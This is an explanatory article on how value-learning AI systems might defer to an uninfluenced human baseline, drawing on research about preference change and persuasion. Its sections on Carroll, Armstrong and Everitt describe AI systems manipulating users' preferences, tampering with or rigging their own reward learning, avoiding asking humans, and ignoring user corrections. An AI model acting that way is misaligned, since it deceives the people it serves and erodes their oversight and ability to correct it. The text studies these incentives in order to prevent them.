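# Defining an uninfluenced human baseline when AI systems are already everywhere

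## What a value learner defers to, and why influence is a problem

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour, ratings or statements and acts on what it infers. A simple example is a news feed that shows a reader more of the kind of story they tend to open. A more elaborate one is a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers. Engineers build systems this way because nobody has managed to write down what people value precisely enough for a machine to follow. The system therefore has to defer to some human judgement, and the baseline is that judgement, whether people actually made it or only would have made it under other conditions.

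Search engines, ranked feeds and chatbots have already had years to influence the judgements a value learner can observe. Several researchers have proposed deferring instead to what people would have judged without that influence. But "without that influence" could mean with one system switched off, with no AI since some chosen date, or after a period of reflection away from AI, and these can give different answers.

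Ana, the reader used as an example throughout, is invented, as are all the figures about her. She has used a ranked feed (one in which software picks and orders the items) since 2016 and a chatbot since 2023. In a survey, she says that 12 of the 20 news items she sees each day should be political. Should a value learner take her at her word?

### From clicks to a reward function

A reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and researchers use it to represent what a person wants. A policy is a rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation. Value learning means estimating the person's reward function from evidence about her and finding a policy that scores well on it.

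The first half relies on revealed preference, an old idea from economics that a person's choices show what she prefers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find the same idea behind most current methods. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Many recommender systems treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the item she finds most rewarding. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people compare answers, developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly.

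People do not always pick what they like best, so these methods usually allow for error. The commonest allowance is a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice c proportional to an exponential:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from the choice, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers have extended the formula to cover direct comparisons, stated goals and ordinary sentences, so a click and a remark like "less politics, please" can both count as evidence about the same reward function.

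Suppose the feed repeatedly offers Ana a political story beside a sports story, and she opens the political one three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so with β set to 1 the learner estimates that she values the political story ln 3, or about 1.1 units, more than the sports story. A few years later she opens the political one nine times out of ten. The odds are now 9 to 1 and the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2 units, so the estimate of how much more she values politics has doubled. She may have become a school governor and started to care about budgets, or the feed may have been showing her the angriest political stories available. The estimate is the same in either case, because the formula has no term for how she came to have her values.

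This is one of several gaps that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify. People make systematic errors, such as being swayed by the wording of a choice or by the first number they hear. More data may not separate these errors from preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that behaviour fits some absurd hypotheses as well as it fits sensible ones, even the hypothesis that a person is working to frustrate her own preferences. Favouring the simpler explanation does not remove the ambiguity. A learner needs some assumption from outside the data about which behaviour to trust, and choosing a baseline means making such an assumption.

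The most important gap here is the assumption that preferences are fixed. Ana's reward function changes, so it matters when someone measures it, and the designer has to decide whether to defer to Ana as she was in 2015, as she is today, or as she might have been.

### How the learner moves its own evidence

From here on, influence means any difference an AI system makes to a person's beliefs or preferences, good or bad, intended or not. An explanation of how a budget works counts as influence, and so does a conspiracy video.

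Defining influence as a difference requires a baseline. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask "relative to what?" and answer with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the system had taken no action. They compare the system's real policy with a do-nothing policy, which stands for the system's absence. Under each policy, a person's reward function could follow various paths over time, some likelier than others. The system influences her if the probabilities of those paths differ between the two policies.

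A value learner needs human judgement as evidence, but its output reaches the same people whose judgement it needs. Ana, for example, forms her view of how much politics is worth reading partly from what the feed shows her. (The next section gives measurements of how large such effects are.) If the designer rewards the learner when users are satisfied, it can score well either by giving people more of what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply.

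Carroll and colleagues illustrate the second route with a woman called Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing Alice's worries about her health produced more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables, so the assistant soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. By then she approves of everything the assistant did, although it might have horrified her when she first asked for help. The instruction "do what the user wants" doesn't specify whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later preferences.

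In a second toy case, a man called Bob starts out not wanting conspiracy theories in his feed. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, because he still judges it by his original preferences, but seeing it turns him into a believer. The system then gains 100 points for each further one, so its total is zero after two steps and 100 after three. If it adds up its reward over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues prove that the same incentive arises in a fairly broad class of models with two possible reward functions. If the long-run average reward after influence exceeds the best available without it by some margin, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by influencing the person.

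Making the system short-sighted blocks the kinds of influence that take time to produce a reward, but it allows other kinds. Clickbait brings an immediate reward and reduces trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will serve it, while one that looks further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning period is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

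This can happen without malice or any internal representation of "manipulation". A user's changing tastes are part of the environment in which the system collects reward, and training favours whatever increases that reward. A recommender trained to maximise long-term clicks has a scoring rule close to the one in Bob's case, because it adds up clicks over time and each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Chatbots trained on human ratings have a related problem. The rater judges an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters her or hides its own weaknesses can raise its own rating.

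These arguments are about which policy would be best under a given scoring rule. They show that a high satisfaction score alone cannot establish that a system served people well, since Alice's assistant would have an excellent score. They do not establish that a particular commercial feed has learned the best-scoring policy, and Carroll and colleagues say that the match between their scoring rules and real training methods depends on simplifications.

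### Two worries that often pass for one

Discussions of AI and human preferences tend to run together two problems that need different remedies.

One kind of influence comes from the learner itself. Once the system is running, it might push people towards preferences that make it easier for the system to score well. This is a problem of incentives, and a designer can address it by changing what the system is rewarded for, or by arranging the learning so that the system's own actions cannot alter what it learns.

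The other is influence already present when learning starts, which affects the evidence the learner uses. Suppose someone builds a value learner tomorrow that has no incentive to change Ana. It asks her how much politics she wants, she says 12, and it delivers 12. The learner has not influenced her, but it defers to the judgement of someone who has used ranked feeds for ten years. If the feed produced part of that 12, the new system will continue the feed's influence even though it has no incentive to do so.

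Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories on the day the system learns his reward function, and the system optimises that function from then on. Its best policy is to keep supplying conspiracy theories. If Bob drifts back to his old view, the best policy is to convert him again, because the system is still optimising the function it recorded on the first day. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, where a system holds preferences fixed by continuing to serve or restore them. Updating the recorded function at regular intervals may not help, because Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories as long as he believes in them.

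Addressing one worry can leave the other untouched. The scrupulous learner that gives Ana her 12 items avoids the first but is fully exposed to the second. The reverse is also possible. A system that began with people no AI had ever reached would start with clean evidence, but if its reward came from their satisfaction, it could begin spoiling that evidence the next day.

The worries do reinforce each other over time. A system's effects on its users become part of the evidence for its next version, and for other companies' systems too. Ana's chatbot arrived in 2023, after seven years of the feed. Its developer played no part in those years and probably had no record of them. Each firm could truthfully deny having changed her very much, though their combined influence might have been large.

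The two kinds of influence also call for different counterfactuals. We can isolate the learner's own influence by asking what Ana would think if this one system did nothing while everything else in her life went on as before. Isolating the influence she brought with her requires imagining a decade or more of her life without the feed, and perhaps without the search engine. That counterfactual is much further from anything anyone has observed, and how much further depends on when each kind of system entered her life.

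### When exposure began, and how many people it reaches

Web search is the oldest of the three layers. Google opened its search engine in 1998, and by July 2025 it had nearly 5 billion users, according to the Independent on Saturday (2025). Search results are ranked, and placing one source first and another fortieth has some influence on what people come to believe, even when they typed the question themselves.

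Ranked feeds came next. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and Instagram switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one in 2016, the year Ana's exposure begins. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns both, averaged 3.64 billion daily users across its apps in the third quarter of 2026. That total overstates the audience for Meta's feeds because it includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly to write to each other. It also leaves out TikTok, YouTube and every other company's feed.

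Chatbots are the newest layer and have spread fastest. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It passed 200 million weekly users in August 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and a billion by the end of July 2026, according to 문 (2026) in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, on the Korean news site iNews24. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach its first billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives ChatGPT 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September 2026.

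The layers are also merging, since a question that once returned a list of links now often returns a finished answer. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in November on an interview in which Adam Fry, an OpenAI manager, put ChatGPT's search-like queries at roughly one-fifth of Google's volume. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, so the fraction is a rough one.

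These numbers all count users, so they measure exposure and are only weak evidence of influence. The 1.2 billion includes people who ask a chatbot for a soup recipe once a week. The totals also overlap heavily, so they shouldn't be added together. Still, such wide exposure limits how much uninfluenced judgement anyone can hope to find. A person who turned 25 in 2026 was about five when Facebook's News Feed appeared and has never lived in a world without Google. She has no adult judgement that predates these systems, so a value learner that requires one will have to estimate it or do without.

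### Ana's answers

Ana is an easier case because she had a settled adult life before the feed, but the proposed baselines still lead to different results for her. The table shows the number of political items, out of 20, that a value learner would conclude Ana wants under each baseline.

| Judgement the learner defers to | In brief | Political items out of 20 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana today | What she says when the survey asks | 12 |
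| System switched off | What she would say if this one system did nothing | 11 |
| Simulated drift | A model's estimate of how her preferences would have changed without the system's influence | 8 |
| Snapshot | A record of her judgement from before a system's deployment | 4 |
| Holdout group | The answer of similar people whom a random draw kept from the system | 9 |
| AI withdrawn, then deliberation | What she says after a period without AI and a discussion with others | 10 |
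| Idealised judgement | What she would conclude with more information, time and clarity than she has | 6 or 13, depending on the order in which she learns things |

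## How far AI has already moved human judgement

Ana's answer of 12 is a problem for a value learner only if AI systems produced a substantial part of it. Researchers can't rerun a person's last ten years without those systems, so they run experiments on smaller questions. They randomly split people into two groups, show one group a slanted search page or give it a persuasive chatbot, and then compare the groups' opinions. They often express the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group past about one in ten of the others.

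In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately slanted the system. The results show that such systems can influence people, but they are only indirect evidence of how Google or ChatGPT has already done so.

### Search pages

The oldest experiments concern the order of search results. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, published by Robert Epstein's research group in 2015, reported five experiments in two countries in which biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. The group usually measures the percentage growth in a candidate's supporters, so a 10-point rise, from 50 supporters in a hundred people to 60, counts as 20%. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the design to other questions, such as whether fracking is dangerous, with 1,137 people. The participants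 in both papers were undecided or had no strong opinion, and such people are the easiest to sway.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI-written summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary ended up about 0.25 standard deviations closer to its position than people who saw none. Their support for related policies clearly shifted only when the summary stressed harms.

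People who read an AI summary may also see less information that disagrees with it. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information. It also cites research in which Google users clicked on a traditional result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did. The questions that trigger a summary may differ from those that don't, so the summary may not account for the whole gap.

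The search experiments took their measurements within the session. They leave open whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

### Writing assistants

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an autocomplete tool offered suggestions slanted to one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' answers had moved towards the tool's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The suggestions shifted people's views more than static text did.

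About 30% of the participants accepted no suggestions, but Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that even people who used none of the suggested text shifted. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not help. One possible explanation is that people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating the ones on the screen, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes. Even someone who rejects a suggestion has spent a moment thinking about it instead of something else.

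Learning values from what people write is also difficult because the words may not be theirs. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 writers in the UK edited AI-written opinion paragraphs only 23% of the time. Even if AI hasn't changed a person's view, what she puts in writing can be a model's version of it.

### Chatbot words in human speech

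Unscripted speech avoids the problem of pasted text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; since extended with data up to April 2026) searched 824,634 podcast episodes of spontaneous conversation for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words ChatGPT does not favour, whose use had followed the same path as "delve" before November 2022.

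In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, then fell to 15% below it. By then, people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of machine writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

The same team ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two words for a thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

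In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a weaker and more uneven pattern in 22.1 million words of podcast speech. Twenty words that chatbots overuse became more frequent by a weighted average of about 23%, while their synonyms barely changed in frequency. But two of the 20 words, "crucial" and "realm", became less common. Anderson and colleagues had no counterfactual like the synthetic control, and they leave open whether AI caused the change.

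Saying "delve" doesn't commit anyone to a view, so changes in its use are weak evidence about values. They are more useful as a warning about baselines. Podcasters who avoid a word because chatbots use it often are still influenced by AI, and a researcher who looked only in the month when use of "delve" fell back past its old level would have found no effect. Yakura and colleagues also concede that ChatGPT may have changed how often people use the comparison words. They conclude that human language can no longer serve as an "independent external anchor" for training AI.

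### Conversations

Conversation has produced some of the largest shifts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

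Ordinary people recruited online moved their partners by 4.7 points relative to the control group. Elite competitive debaters who had done about eight hours of paid research moved theirs by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by about 14. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not reliably improve their results.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to a debater's message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by just under 7 pence.

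These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on policy views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

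Other experiments also found that chatbots can persuade, though by differing amounts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that six-minute chats shifted US voters' views of presidential candidates, which are often firm, by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days but did not make them more confident.

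All these researchers assigned their participants a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's existing view of it. The others had an unmodified assistant, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

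Eight weeks of covert argument by an AI assistant moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert assistant rarely had a chance to bring up the topic, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the assistant raised basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

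Rarity does not fully explain the result, because users whose habits gave the assistant the most openings saw more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention has much less effect than a sustained discussion. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it. These discussions moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

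### Why a small effect can sit on top of a large one

The people in the comparison groups had all been exposed to AI. Even Epstein's early participants were used to search engines, and Hackenburg's control group spent its session talking to ChatGPT. Velez's control group used a chatbot for eight weeks, and the study asked participants who already had an AI assistant elsewhere to bring over a summary of their preferences from it. Any effect that ordinary chatbots have on people was present in both groups, so it disappears when the researchers subtract one group's answers from the other's.

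Write J(h) for a person's judgement after h hours of exposure to some system. An experiment that gives her d extra hours estimates

J(h + d) − J(h)

but the distance between her present judgement and an uninfluenced one is

J(h) − J(0).

A researcher could measure the effect of a few hours and scale it up if J were a straight line, but scaling up gives the wrong answer if J rises steeply at first and then flattens.

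Suppose that Ana would want 8 political items today if she had never used the feed, that the feed pulls her towards 12, and that every 500 hours of use closes half of the remaining gap. After h hours, she would want J(h) = 12 − 4 × (1/2)^(h/500) items. She has used the feed for about an hour a day since 2016, or roughly 3,500 hours.

| Hours on the feed | Political items Ana wants | Change over the last 500 hours |
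|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | – |
| 500 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,500 | 11.50 | 0.50 |
| 3,500 (today) | 11.97 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 (after the experiment) | 11.98 | 0.02 |

A researcher now pays a group of people exactly like Ana to spend another 500 hours on the feed, and compares them with a group who stay at 3,500 hours. The difference is about 0.02 items, which the researcher correctly reports as close to nothing. Scaling it up to 3,500 hours gives about 0.1 items, but the feed has moved Ana by almost 4.

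In at least one experiment, repeated exposure kept shifting opinion, but by less each time. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, had undecided voters make up to three searches with the same slant. On the researchers' measure, support for the favoured candidate had grown by 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. An experiment that started at the third search would have measured only about a tenth of the total increase. The data come from 2016, the researchers did not preregister their methods, and one critic has argued that their measure is a poor guide to impact. Three searches in a session are also very different from ten years of using a feed.

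The example shows that a large total effect is possible, not that one occurred. The experiment would also have found nothing if Ana would have wanted 12 items anyway. A flat curve also doesn't explain every small result. Few of Velez's participants could have spent years hearing chatbots argue about basic income, and one open conversation moved them by 21 points, so they had plenty of room to move. A flat curve is more plausible for something a system does in every session for years, such as making a certain amount of politics seem normal.

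Taking the feed away for a month would not return Ana to the top row of the table, which limits what we can learn from the feed experiments on X and Meta's platforms. A control group that never received a ranked feed, like the one Twitter maintained, comes closer to that row.

### The sceptical reading

Even if the arithmetic is right, there are reasons to doubt that AI has moved people far. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect they measured to the effect of campaign advertisements on how voters rate a candidate, which is known to be small. They also had to pay people to keep chatting, and even then abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their 14-minute exchanges are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Most of the effect of those exchanges had gone within months.

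People were also heavily influenced long before AI. Ana had parents, teachers and a newspaper, and an hour on the feed replaced an hour of something else, perhaps television. Even if the feed shaped her views a great deal, they might have been much the same had she watched television instead. Hackenburg and colleagues argue similarly that the benefits of AI persuasion depend on what it displaces, since much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading.

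The sceptic has a good case on specific opinions, because experiments that tested for effects directly often found small or temporary ones. The case is much weaker for slow changes in what people regard as normal or worth their attention, because none of these experiments ran for longer than a few months.

For a value learner, the direction of the effect on each person matters as well as its size. Parents and local newspapers influence different people in different directions, so many of their effects cancel when a system averages over a million users. But the same handful of chatbots talk to millions of people, an arrangement Yakura and colleagues liken to a hub with spokes. If those chatbots all shift judgements the same way, even a one-point shift will remain in the average, and collecting more data will only narrow the margin of error around the shifted answer.

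## Learning that the system itself cannot influence

People who build a value learner today can't undo the influence of earlier feeds and chatbots, but they can choose how the new system learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out what it would take to stop a system from steering its own learning. It considers a system that learns its reward function while already acting on it, as a feed does when it keeps updating its picture of a user. Such a system may be able to push its learning towards whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy.

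### One child, two parents

Their running example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks either the mother or the father and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well in, so a child who hears "banker" earns a reward of 10, and a child who hears "doctor" earns 1.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formal version, an environment μ specifies how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. Each parent could give either answer, so the child faces four possible environments and starts with a probability for each, called a prior. A history h is the record of what the agent did and saw, such as "asked mother, heard banker". A reward-learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R given a complete history, written P(R | h). The child's rule gives the banker reward function probability 1 after any history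 containing the answer "banker", and gives the doctor reward function probability 1 after any history containing "doctor".

A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In symbols, the sum

Σₕ P(h | π) · E[R | h]

has the same value for every policy π. Here P(h | π) is the probability that the policy leads to history h, and E[R | h] is the average of the reward functions the process might return after that history, weighted by their probabilities. The condition must also hold from any point partway through, given what has happened so far.

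Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires a fixed rule, P(R | μ), that links each environment to a reward function, or to probabilities for several. All the agent's learning then consists of finding out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The last term is ordinary updating on evidence. The agent's actions can affect how quickly it discovers the right reward function, but not which one is right.

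The child follows the same rule throughout, and whether the child can manipulate it depends on the prior.

| What the child believes before asking | Chance the mother says "banker" | Chance the father says "banker" | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
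| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and asking either of them reveals it.

If all four combinations are equally likely, the child's expected reward is 5.5 whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But no fixed rule assigns a career to each environment. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would make the child certain of banking, and asking the father would make it certain of medicine, so the rule would have to assign both careers to the same environment.

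A child who already knows that the parents disagree learns nothing by asking one of them. It chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the mother because banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking her is now the worse choice by the standards of either career, so the child gives up reward by both standards to change which one applies. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. Any riggable process can lead to one if its reward functions are replaced with suitable others.

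### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if its own colour wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the rewards for the two colours, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. With or without the swap, there is a one-half chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is far easier than winning, so the agent's best policy is to make the swap and throw the game.

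*Uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier blog post on the same idea, gives an example closer to value learning. An agent can wait for a human to say which of two reward functions is correct, or it can pick one at random. If the human was equally likely to choose either, picking at random leaves the odds unchanged, but it removes the human from the decision.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one. A later post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child then hears "banker" and "doctor" exactly as often as it would from two independent parents, but the ghost's opinion now determines the answer whichever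 parent it asks.

The two cases differ once the child learns something new. If it finds the mother's diary, it may discover that she is more likely than the father to say "banker", and it can then rig the result by asking her. Finding the ghost's diary would change its expectations equally for both parents. A process that is unriggable but influenceable therefore depends on a coincidence that extra information will usually destroy.

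The theorem also implies that the chess player would still throw its games under some uninfluenceable process, because processes with the same expected results have the same best policies. The rule linking environments to rewards would be very strange, but the definition allows strange rules. It requires the reward function to depend on facts outside the agent's control, and the designer must decide which facts.

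### The reward that someone would have written

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence what it learns, because the reward is already written. If we tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own. But if we tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written in the next hour if we had never turned the agent on, its learning is again uninfluenceable. It can still write on the paper, but what it writes carries no information about what would otherwise have been there.

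The general method is to choose a fixed default policy, π₀, and ask what the original learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed it:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

The agent's real policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so nothing the agent does can change the result. The default can be a policy that does nothing, which the next section covers, or a policy that asks a question.

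They tested this in a small grid with the mother two squares east of the agent, the father one square west, a pile of money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and every move carried a penalty of 0.1. Before asking either parent, an agent treated the two careers as equally likely to be correct. The default policy was to walk east to the mother, so the correct career was whichever one she would name. They trained an ordinary agent and a counterfactual agent 1,000 times on each version of the problem.

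| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
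| Parents agree, either career equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents disagree, the ordinary agent already knows that the mother will say "banker", but its reward function changes only when it hears her say it, so it wastes moves visiting her. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, and an answer would reduce that to zero. The avoidance is the more worrying behaviour for a value learner, because the agent does better by its own reckoning if it never finds out what people want.

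However, the true scores depend on the default policy, and the mathematics gives no reason to favour one parent over the other. If Armstrong and colleagues had made "walk west to the father" the default, the father's word would have been correct. The ordinary agent's true score in the third row would then have been 5.2 instead of 2.45. In the first row, it would have collected money when it should have become a doctor, and its true score would have been −0.5.

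### A safe policy, and what it costs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) develops the same approach with a fixed "safe" policy, chosen to have as little effect as possible on what the user says. In its example, an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function initially favours rocks by mistake. Walking past the user corrects the reward function, and stepping on certain squares lets the agent change it directly. An ordinary agent does best by making both rocks and diamonds valuable and collecting everything. A counterfactual agent instead calculates what the reward function would have become under a safe policy of going to the user and staying there. It concludes that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it collects those.

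Everitt and colleagues also describe direct learning, in which the agent treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact and everything the user says as evidence about it. Given some assumptions about how the user's feedback affects the world, an agent using either method has only one reason to interfere with that feedback, which is to make it more informative. Such interference is usually welcome, but it could include interrogating the user forcefully.

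A counterfactual agent has to estimate something that never happened. Everitt and colleagues say it can do so if the processes that produce the feedback are stable, learnable and the same in the real and imagined worlds. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a prediction system that gets evidence of what happens without its influence, because its output is sometimes erased before anyone reads it. The system always predicts what will happen if its output is erased, so it gains nothing from a prediction that comes true because people believed it. Comparing that prediction with one that assumes people do read the output gives an estimate of how much the output would change events. The post extends the idea to an agent that acts in the world. This agent chooses as if a default action, rather than its own, had determined the things it should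 not influence, which is close to the path-specific objectives in a later section.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a more practical method, in which the agent receives feedback on an action chosen separately from the one it carries out. In a simulated 3D world, standard algorithms tampered with their feedback, while agents trained with this method did not and still performed their tasks well.

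Preventing an agent from influencing its learning process can also prevent the user from correcting the agent. Suppose the agent does something the safe policy would never have done, and the user objects. A counterfactual agent may ignore the correction because the user would have had nothing to object to under the safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process requires designers to get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent plans as though nobody will ever change its learning process, so it has no reason to resist if somebody does.

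### Earlier influence counts as fact

All these guarantees concern the actions of one agent. Suppose that, an hour ago, a con artist talked the writer into putting a particular reward in the envelope. The new agent had no part in this and can't change what is on the paper, so its learning is still uninfluenceable, even though it will learn exactly what the con artist wanted.

Ana's survey answer is in the same position. Consider two environments. In one, she would want 12 political items a day with or without the ranked feed. In the other, she would have wanted 8, and the feed moved her to 12. She says 12 in both. A designer could choose either of these rules for the new value learner:

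- The right number is the one Ana gives before the new system starts. This gives 12 in both environments.
- The right number is the one Ana would have given if she had never used the feed. This gives 12 in one environment and 8 in the other.

Both rules are uninfluenceable, because neither depends on anything the new learner does. A learner following the rule based on what Ana says is certain of its answer as soon as it reads her survey. A learner following the rule that removes the feed learns nothing from the survey, because she would have said 12 either way. If it considered the two environments equally likely before reading the survey, it still does afterwards, and its best estimate is 10. It would need other evidence about what the feed did to her, and most of the baselines in the coming sections are attempts to find or replace that evidence.

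The counterfactual construction doesn't supply an uninfluenced baseline, because it removes only the new system and leaves the feed running. Direct learning could correct for the feed, because it needs a model of how a person's words relate to what she really wants, and that model could include the feed's effect. But as Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn this model from its data, and the designer has to supply it. The learner will subtract 4 from Ana's answer of 12 items if the designer assumes that the feed added 4, and will leave the answer at 12 if the designer assumes that it added none.

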